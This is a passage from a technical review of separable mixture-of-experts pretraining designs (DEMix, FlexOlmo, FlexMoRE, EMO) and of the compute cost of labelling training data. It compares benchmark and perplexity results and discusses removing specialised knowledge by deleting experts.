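### How a larger model can hide the cost

A mixture of experts has many more total parameters than active ones, and the extra parameters can make it more capable. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by training a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) and a standard mixture of experts on the same 130 billion tokens. Both had one billion active parameters, but the mixture had 14 billion in total. The dense model averaged 28.7 across five groups of tests, and the mixture averaged 33.9.

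The extra stored parameters therefore added about five points at roughly the same compute. A model with separable experts could lose five points because of the separation and still score as well as a dense model. To measure how much separation lowers scores, researchers need to compare the separable model with a standard mixture of experts that has the same number of active parameters and the same total.

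### DEMix, with one expert for each source

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, tested their design against several dense models but did not make that comparison. They trained on text from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. They replaced each layer's MLP with eight experts, one per source, each as large as the original MLP. They used the source label to send each whole document to one expert, while attention and the token embeddings were trained on all the documents.

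The table shows average perplexity on the eight sources (lower is better) for four sizes of model, measured in active parameters.

| Model | 125 million | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20.6 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Dense, equal data from each source | 19.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| The same, with a control token for the source | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
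| DEMix, expert chosen by label | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, weighted mix of experts | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

At each size, the models trained for about 48 hours on the same number of processors, and each update took the same amount of computation. But their total parameter counts differed greatly. The smallest DEMix model had 512 million parameters, and the largest had 7 billion, more than five times as many as the dense model it was compared with.

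DEMix trained its experts on equal amounts of data, so the fairest dense baseline is the one trained on equal amounts from each source. Compared with that baseline, choosing the expert by label helped a lot in the smallest model and hurt slightly in the largest. At the largest size, a dense model with a control token, a simple form of conditional training, beat both. DEMix stored five times as many parameters, which should have been a large advantage, so tying experts to sources probably hurt performance more than these comparisons show.

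DEMix did worse than ordinary dense training on sources that overlap with others. In the largest model, perplexity worsened from 28.4 to 30.6 on Reddit comments and from 13.8 to 14.6 on general web pages. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that varied sources benefit from sharing parameters with the rest of the data. In the same model, DEMix improved perplexity from 13.5 to 12.2 on computer science papers and from 14.0 to 12.6 on product reviews.

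Mixing the experts' outputs recovered some of this loss. The weight of each expert follows from Bayes' rule:

weight of expert j ∝ p(text so far | expert j) · p(j)

Here p(j) is the expected share of source j, which the researchers estimated from about 100,000 tokens of similar text. The method matters most on text from unfamiliar sources. On eight new sources, the largest DEMix model had a perplexity of 21.1 with the best single expert and 17.0 with a mix, compared with 17.1 for the balanced dense model. But every expert must process the text before the model can calculate the weights, so the mix loses the advantage of having few active parameters.

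### Why DEMix fails when one source dominates

Gururangan and colleagues assumed that every source had enough text to give its expert an equal share of training. Roland and colleagues dropped that assumption when they tested DEMix on the children's stories they used for GRAM. One expert covered 44 of the 48 topics, and four others covered one topic each. DEMix's compute ratio was 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the retained topics, while GRAM's was about 0.95 on both.

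Roland and colleagues blame the lack of a core MLP that is always on. Without one, each expert had to learn the basics of storytelling by itself, and an expert for a single topic had only about a fiftieth of the data.

This explains the low score on the small topics better than the low score on general stories, whose expert had most of the data. The way training was divided may also have lowered the general score. If the test kept DEMix's rule of equal shares, the general expert received only a fifth of the training, which alone would give a compute ratio of around 0.2. Either way, the design is a poor fit for a developer who wants to isolate a small subject such as virology.

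### How FlexOlmo combines experts trained apart

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, solves this problem by starting every expert from a finished general model. Its main purpose is to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the procedure:

1. A developer trains an ordinary dense model with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of public web text.
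2. Each data owner copies this model and places a second MLP, identical at first, beside the public one in every layer.
3. The owner trains only the new MLP and its row of the router, on 50 billion tokens of private data. The public MLP and the attention layers stay frozen.
4. The developer collects the new MLPs and stacks their router rows into one router. No further training is necessary.

The experts are compatible because each is trained alongside the same frozen public model, although none is trained with the other experts before the merger. Without this shared model, the combined model's average score was 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full procedure.

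Each expert's row in the router starts as the average embedding of 1,000 documents from its owner's data, so the rows differ from the outset. Each private expert's score is also lowered slightly, because the expert was trained alongside only the public expert and the router would otherwise choose it too often after the merger. An optional last step trains the router on public documents that resemble the private data, which raised the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 47.8.

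### FlexOlmo against a model trained on pooled data

The controlled comparison used four experts, one each for public text, mathematics, educational text and code. Shi and colleagues also trained a standard mixture of experts, starting from the same public model, on all the data pooled. Training this mixture took about twice as much compute per token, so at equal compute it was trained on about half as much data.

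| Tests | Public model | FlexOlmo | Pooled, equal compute | Pooled, double compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.4 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Five tests with written answers | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 | 60.2 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 27.1 | 30.8 | 28.9 | 32.5 |
| AGIEval (admission exams) | 39.0 | 45.8 | 41.5 | 48.1 |
| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 35.6 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 54.4 |
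| Mathematics | 8.1 | 50.7 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| Code | 1.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| Average | 36.9 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 51.5 |

At equal compute, FlexOlmo was 1.5 points ahead of the pooled model. Both were mixtures of experts, so FlexOlmo didn't have the advantage that DEMix had over a dense model. Doubling the compute raised the pooled model's average by 5.2 points. At that rate, it would have needed about 20% more compute to match FlexOlmo. The lead is uncertain because the researchers used only 100 questions for each subtask, and the choice of questions alone could plausibly move the average by half a point or more.

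FlexOlmo's lead seems to come from training steps that take less compute, which let it train on twice as much text, and not from keeping the data separate. With the same amount of data, the model trained on pooled data scored higher on all eight groups of tests, by 3.7 points on average. The gap was largest for code and multi-step reasoning. Keeping the data separate may therefore not hurt performance when compute is the limit, but a developer with limited data would do better to pool it.

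These figures also cover only the training that followed the public model's first trillion tokens. They show how much capability a developer loses by using separable experts to add specialised data to a finished general model. That is an easier case than training separable experts from the start.

The full version of FlexOlmo, with one public and seven private experts, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. This gap is weak evidence of how much capability is lost by training experts separately, because the full version has 37 billion total parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, nearly three times as many as the public model. It was also trained on much more data, and this larger comparison did not include a model trained on the pooled data.

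The comparison with OLMo 2, the institute's own dense model, has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues added experts for mathematics and code to a checkpoint of OLMo 2 trained on four trillion tokens. The resulting model averaged 52.8, while the released OLMo 2, which used the same training compute, averaged 49.8. But the model with experts took 2.5 times as much computation to run and was about twice as large, because each expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters.

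### Are all those parameters necessary?

Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, tested how much FlexOlmo depends on its large total parameter count. They took six of its released private experts and replaced each one's difference from the public expert with a low-rank approximation, the same kind of compact add-on as a LoRA adapter. The compressed model had 10.75 billion parameters and averaged 47.2, while the original with full-size experts had 33.27 billion and averaged 45.5.

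The improvement is doubtful, because Pirchert and colleagues chose the size of each add-on by its scores on the same benchmarks. The mathematics expert also got worse when compressed. Still, a model with a third of the parameters did about as well, so FlexOlmo probably doesn't need its large parameter count to offset a big loss in capability. The approach doesn't reduce training compute, since the researchers derived every add-on from an already trained, full-size expert.

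### What an expert loses by seeing only narrow data

FlexOlmo's private experts are poor general models by themselves. The code expert scored 38.7 on the nine multiple-choice tests, 30 points below the public model it started from. This gap exaggerates the problem because Shi and colleagues tested the experts without the public expert that was present during their training, as Pirchert and colleagues point out. The combined model, whose router can send general questions to the public expert, scored 71.0 on the same tests.

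A frozen general expert doesn't always protect a model's existing abilities enough, though. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added separate experts to a model already trained as a chat assistant, each beside a frozen copy of the original MLPs. When they fine-tuned the mathematics expert only on mathematics, the expert and frozen copy together scored 15.7 on chat, compared with 48.9 for the original assistant, and 22.1 on factual knowledge, compared with 28.5.

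Mixing general examples into the fine-tuning brought the chat score back to 40.9 and the knowledge score to 28.8. The mathematics score was also higher, at 41.9 instead of 33.6. The losses without general examples arose in fine-tuning, so they may be smaller in pretraining, where FlexOlmo's combined model kept its general ability. They still suggest that an expert needs some general data of its own, as GRAM's modules needed some training on general text.

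### How EMO groups experts without labels

EMO, also from the Allen Institute for AI, trains experts to specialise by subject without subject labels. Each layer of Wang and colleagues' model has one expert that is always on and 127 others for the router to choose from. In a standard mixture of experts, the router can choose any expert for each token. Because the words in a document usually concern the same subject, EMO restricts the router to the same limited pool of experts for every token in the document.

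The router first scores every expert for every token as usual. It then averages these probabilities over the T tokens of the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

pool = the d experts with the largest (1/T) · Σ pᵢ(xₜ)

Each token uses experts from this pool. Suppose the pool has 32 experts and the document is a football report. Different words can use different experts, but training on the report updates only those 32 and the shared parts of the network. Other football reports are likely to use a similar pool, and over time that group of experts becomes good at sport.

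Load balancing makes it harder to restrict each document to a pool of experts. Training usually balances the load over a handful of documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards all the experts. Wang and colleagues balanced it over a much larger batch, which let different documents use different experts and made training stable.

The pool size used in training also affects how well the full model performs. A model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 33.6 on MMLU when it could use every expert, because it had never trained that way. Choosing a random pool size for each training document, from 8 to all 127 experts, raised the score to 38.1.

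### Nearly as good as a standard mixture of experts

The comparison between EMO and a standard model is the most closely matched in this section. Both models had the same architecture, with one billion active parameters and 14 billion in total, and trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues tried the same three learning rates for each, and the same value worked best for both.

| Tests | Standard, 130B tokens | EMO, 130B tokens | Standard, 1T tokens | EMO, 1T tokens |
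|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 51.0 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 37.5 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Average of the five rows | 33.9 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 38.9 |

EMO scored close to the standard model but was behind on four of the five rows after 130 billion tokens, and on the same four after a trillion. Its average was lower by 0.7 points in the shorter runs and 1.0 in the longer ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that EMO matches the standard model. Chance could explain either gap, but the repeated pattern makes a small real disadvantage more likely than none.

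A small cost in points may again be a large one in compute. The standard model's average rose by 5.9 points when its training data grew from 130 billion to a trillion tokens. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, the standard model would have reached EMO's final average after

1,000 · 7.7^(−0.98/5.92) ≈ 710

billion tokens, for a compute ratio of about 0.7. The estimate is rough, since half a point of noise in either direction would put the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 0.85. It does show why "matches" is too strong a word for a one-point gap this late in training.

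### Running the model with a fraction of its experts

In return, a developer can keep only the experts that matter for one subject and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by how strongly the router favoured them on a few sample questions, separately for each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro and for GSM8K. When the prompts contained solved examples, one sample question was enough to choose the experts well. The table shows EMO's scores after a trillion tokens, without further training.

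| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 (a quarter) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 (an eighth) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 (a sixteenth) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered scores by about one point, and keeping an eighth lowered them by up to three. The standard mixture of experts lost more than 10 points with a quarter of its experts and about 15 with an eighth. A better method of choosing the experts helped the standard model only when it kept many of them.

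EMO's losses are somewhat larger than they look, because random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU. With an eighth of its experts, the model lost about a sixth of its margin over guessing. The smaller versions need less memory but the same computation per token, because each token still uses eight experts.

In the 130-billion-token experiments, EMO reduced to 32 experts did at least as well on individual subjects as a standard 32-expert model trained from scratch. However, EMO could use a different 32 experts for each subject, while the standard model had to use the same 32 for all of them. On MMLU's miscellaneous questions, which belong to no single subject, the reduced EMO did worse than the standard model. Wang and colleagues left these questions out of their averages because the reduced versions are meant for particular subjects.

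A developer can also add the pool rule late in training. Wang and colleagues took a standard model after a trillion tokens and applied the rule for a final 50 billion. With all its experts, this model scored 42.3 on MMLU, almost the same as EMO. With a quarter of them, it scored 38.8, a loss of 3.5 points compared with EMO's 1.4. Adding the rule late therefore gave the model some of EMO's ability to work with fewer experts, but it didn't clearly prevent a loss in the full model's performance, since its scores on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K were still about one point below the standard model's.

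### Removing data or only shrinking the model

A model that keeps only the experts useful for biology can still know some chemistry. Of the three designs, FlexOlmo provides the strongest removal. Its attention layers and public expert are frozen while a private expert trains, so deleting that expert and its router row leaves no parameters that learned directly from the private data. This should be as thorough as data filtering, provided the other datasets don't contain the same information. The optional router training leaves a faint trace of the private data, because it uses public documents chosen for their resemblance to the private ones.

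Shi and colleagues tested this by deleting the news expert from the full model. The model's score for continuing news articles fell, while its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The full model had scored 80.7 on the news task and the public model 76.0, so a clean removal should lower the score by only about five points. The test is therefore better evidence that deletion leaves other abilities intact than that it removes a skill. Deleting the mathematics expert would be a more demanding test, since the public model scored only 8 on mathematics.

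DEMix also allows a developer to delete a chosen source, but less completely. In the smallest model, deleting a source's expert raised the average perplexity on that source from 18.2 to 28.5. A model trained with old books in place of that source reached 30.6. Measured in loss, deletion produced roughly 86% of the increase that came from never training on the source. The remaining knowledge could be in the attention layers and embeddings, which learned from all eight sources. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deletion doesn't guarantee forgetting. They didn't try to restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning, so it isn't known how easily an attacker could recover it.

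Experiments with EMO have so far shown only that it can shrink a model. EMO does not use labels to match documents to particular experts, and its shared expert and attention layers learn from all the data. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a future use, that a developer could switch off the experts associated with gambling or risky biomedical knowledge. Their experiments measure how well a reduced model performs on the subject it keeps, but not how much knowledge of other subjects remains. To test removal, researchers could delete the experts that EMO uses most for one subject, measure the loss on that subject and related ones, and then try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

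## How much does labelling the training data add?

Most comparisons in earlier sections leave out the resources needed to produce the labels. When a neural network generates them, this can take anywhere from a fraction of a percent of the training compute to more than the whole training run. Labels also take up space in the training text.

### A rule of thumb

To process one token, a network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A labelling model with n parameters therefore needs about 2n operations per token. Training needs about three times as many per parameter. A model with N parameters uses 2N operations to make its prediction and about 4N more to work out how each parameter should change. If the labeller reads the same D tokens that the model trains on, then

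labelling / training = 2nD / 6ND = n / (3N)

The amount of text cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two networks. For a mixture of experts, N includes only the active parameters. If the model trains on the text several times, labelling adds relatively less compute, because the labeller processes the text only once.

| Labeller | Model in training | Labelling compute as a share of training |
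|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 124 million | 33% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.3% |
| 7 billion | 1.7 billion | 137% |
| 8 billion | 1.6 billion | 167% |

The first row matches the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues, whose classifier was as large as the model they trained. The second is an invented example of a large commercial model. The third matches *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini and colleagues scored text with both a 7-billion-parameter model and a small classifier. The last matches the topic labels in MeCo.

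Real training runs often need more than 6N operations per token. *Deep Ignorance* reports about 8.3N, mainly because its training code saved memory by repeating some calculations. This higher figure would reduce labelling's share by about a quarter.

### Topic labels that cost more than they saved

Gao and colleagues estimate that writing MeCo's topic labels took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. Training the 1.6-billion-parameter model took 1,536 GPU-hours, so labelling about doubled the total. The rule of thumb gives a higher figure for labelling, around 2,560 GPU-hours.

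Part of the difference probably arises because the labeller read only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, while the model trained on the full text. The two figures would match if the labeller read about three fifths of the text. The labelling time also includes reading instructions and writing an answer for every document, and the hardware may have run the two jobs at different speeds.

The model trained with topics scored 56.6%, almost the same as the standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. In this experiment, the topic model used a third fewer tokens, but labelling brought its total compute to about 3,040 GPU-hours, about a third more than the standard model's 2,304.

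A labeller pays for itself in a single run only if it costs less than the training it saves. Suppose labels reduce the required data by a fraction s. The developer then labels and trains on (1 − s)D tokens instead of training on D, and comes out ahead if

n / (3N) < s / (1 − s)

If labels cut training compute by one third, labelling saves compute overall only if the labeller has fewer than 1.5 times as many parameters as the model. With the 20% saving that *Beyond URLs* found for free-form topics, the limit is 0.75 times. An 8-billion-parameter labeller could therefore save more compute than it uses if the model has at least 11 billion parameters and the 20% saving holds at that size.

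### Labels that cost almost nothing

Gao and colleagues needed no labelling model for their main experiments because they used web addresses as labels. Most large text collections come from Common Crawl, which already records the address of each page.

Labelling data with simple rules also takes little compute. Korbak and colleagues used an ordinary code checker to find breaches of Python's style guide, and they found most kinds of personal information by matching patterns such as those of phone numbers. Quality scores can also take almost no extra compute if the developer has already run a classifier to filter the data, as in the EPFL studies.

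Labels for norms are harder to get from web addresses. An address might identify a forum with many offensive posts, but it doesn't show which sentences are offensive. Collections of books or private documents may have no addresses.

### What labelling trillions of tokens has cost

*MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small language models, compares two ways of labelling data by quality at the scale of commercial pretraining. For 15 trillion tokens, a neural classifier would take about 6,000 GPU-hours. fastText, a much simpler classifier based on words and short phrases, would take under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 processors and no GPUs. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) gives the same comparison and specifies H100 GPUs, the type that Gao and colleagues used.

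More detailed labels take more compute. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion web pages, or 24 trillion tokens. Its half-billion-parameter labeller classified each page in twelve categories, including subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. This took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD MI300Xs, or about a week on 512 of them. The neural classifier in *MiniCPM4* used about one-ninth as many GPU-hours per token, although the GPUs differ.

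Multiplying Gao and colleagues' training time by the increase in parameters and tokens gives about 14 million GPU-hours for a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 24 trillion tokens. The twelve labels would add about 0.6% to that. The rule of thumb gives 0.17%, which is too low by a factor of three or four in this case.

The main reason is probably that the labeller writes out its answers. A network can read many tokens of a page at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. Essential AI measured how many pages each GPU could label per second.

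| Labeller | Average length of answer | Pages per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 791 tokens | 1.4 |
| 0.5 billion | 791 tokens | 5.1 |
| 0.5 billion | 51 tokens | 50.9 |
| 0.5 billion, no instructions in the prompt | 51 tokens | 70.3 |
| 0.5 billion, no instructions, no written answer | none | 189.2 |

Making the labeller 64 times smaller made it only 3.6 times faster, while shortening its answers made it ten times faster. The last row uses a classification head, a small added layer that outputs the labels directly. Essential AI didn't use one for the full dataset but hoped to explore this later.

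Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) also found in *propella-1* that smaller labelling models save less computing time than their size suggests. On the same type of GPU, their 0.6-billion-parameter model was only 1.8 times as fast as their 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also agreed less with the reference labels, scoring 0.73 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer with a large training run might reasonably pay for the larger model's better labels.

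Building the labeller can also take more compute than running it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering biological-threat material out of 550 billion tokens took 0.83% of the training compute for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. About 70% of that went into preparing the classifier, mostly into generating and labelling examples with a 70-billion-parameter model. Running the classifier took little compute because it only had to check documents flagged by a list of suspicious terms.

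Developers incur these costs whether they use the labels to filter text, tag it or route it to a module. Labelling therefore adds to the cost of all three methods relative to standard pretraining, but doesn't give filtering an advantage over the other two. Methods that tolerate missing labels, as GRAM and SGTM partly do, might work with a cheaper labeller.

Rathi and Radford lowered a weak classifier's threshold so that it flagged more text, including more harmless text. They found that filtering could still be highly effective with enough pretraining compute. Their better classifiers labelled individual tokens but used only a small fraction as much compute as pretraining.

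### Is labelling cheap for large models?

Korbak and colleagues argue that labelling the data for conditional training adds little compute compared with pretraining. They say that the labeller can be much smaller than the model, and that a developer can make it faster by training a compact copy or storing its parameters with less precision.

Their argument is convincing for a property that a small network can recognise. Detecting insults doesn't get harder as the model being trained gets larger, so n can stay fixed while N grows. The argument is less convincing for properties that take careful judgement to recognise, such as whether an argument is subtly misleading. If only a labeller as large as the model can judge this reliably, labelling adds a third to the training compute at any scale, and more if the labeller has to write out its reasoning.

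A developer can also spread the cost over several training runs. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that annotating its full pretraining dataset took about three days on eight H100 GPUs, and that models of any size can reuse the annotations. If k models train on the same text, the added share becomes

n / (3 · (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₖ))

Even MeCo's topic labelling seems to add relatively less compute when several models share the labels. Gao and colleagues trained standard models of four sizes on DCLM, which took 9,302 GPU-hours in total. Using one set of topic labels for all four would have added about 16% to that total. Public labels can be shared across even more training runs. Essential AI released its labels, and Idahl and colleagues released annotations for more than three billion documents.

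### What happens when the norms change?

A developer can reuse the labels only while it still wants the same ones. If it tightens its definition of harmful advice, for example, it may have to label the whole dataset again, and it may revise that definition several times.

Storing scores instead of yes-or-no labels avoids some of this work. If the dataset contains each sentence's estimated probability of being offensive, the developer can change the threshold for a bad token without running the classifier again. Storing several properties also lets the developer combine them into new rules later. Idahl and colleagues label 18 in a single pass, including commercial bias, reasoning depth and the presence of personal information.

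If a new norm depends on a property nobody recorded, a developer still has to process all the text again. Essential AI suggests that a classification head would let the developer keep a reusable numerical summary of each document. Training a small classifier on those summaries would take far less compute than reprocessing the text. However, a summary might omit the detail that the new norm depends on.

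For a large model, relabelling rarely accounts for most of the compute. Correcting the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on the old labels, so teaching it the new norm requires at least some further training. A full new pretraining run would take about 300 times as much compute as relabelling in the example with a 1-billion-parameter labeller and a 100-billion-parameter model. The need to retrain is therefore a stronger objection to putting norms into pretraining than the need to relabel. Writing clear definitions also takes staff time, which these compute figures don't include. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks writing 8,000 words of definitions.

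### How many tokens do labels use?

Labels use compute during training too, because the model has to process them. If an average sentence has 25 tokens, putting a control token before each one adds 4% to the token count. A short, eight-token web address adds 0.8% to a 1,000-token document. A full 30-token address would add 3% to that document and 15% to a 200-token page. The tags in *Safety Pretraining* take up much less than 5% of the whole dataset, because only unsafe text contains them.

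Leaving labels out of the loss saves very little of this compute, mainly the final step of predicting the label itself. The model still processes each label in nearly every layer so that it can use the label to predict the text that follows, and the backward pass for that text also runs through the label's position. Labels also take up part of the context window, the limited number of tokens that a model can process together.

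With a fixed token budget, labels replace some of the text. The notes in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* make up only about 0.55% of the training mixture and fit inside the usual context window, so they don't slow training steps. The padding around annotated documents used more compute than the notes did. It took up much of the compute in a later stage that required about 220 GPU-hours for the smaller model, compared with 790 for a full pretraining run. According to the paper, this waste comes from its implementation, and packing documents together should remove most of it.

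Longer annotations can displace much more text. *Search From the Start* (2026) compares standard pretraining with a method that adds annotations to prepare a model for search. At equal compute, its 1.4-billion-parameter models each processed 44 billion tokens, but only 28.2 billion of the annotated model's tokens came from documents, and the other 36% were annotations. The paper's GPU-time totals also exclude producing the annotations.

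A control token before every sentence has a much smaller effect, which would probably not show up on benchmarks. Judging by how much extra tokens raised the standard model's score in MeCo's main experiment, replacing 4% of the 160-billion-token budget with labels would lower the average by less than 0.1 points, well within the noise. But the same loss of text would give a compute ratio of about 0.96, a shortfall as large as the one Roland and colleagues measured for GRAM on general text in their main test.
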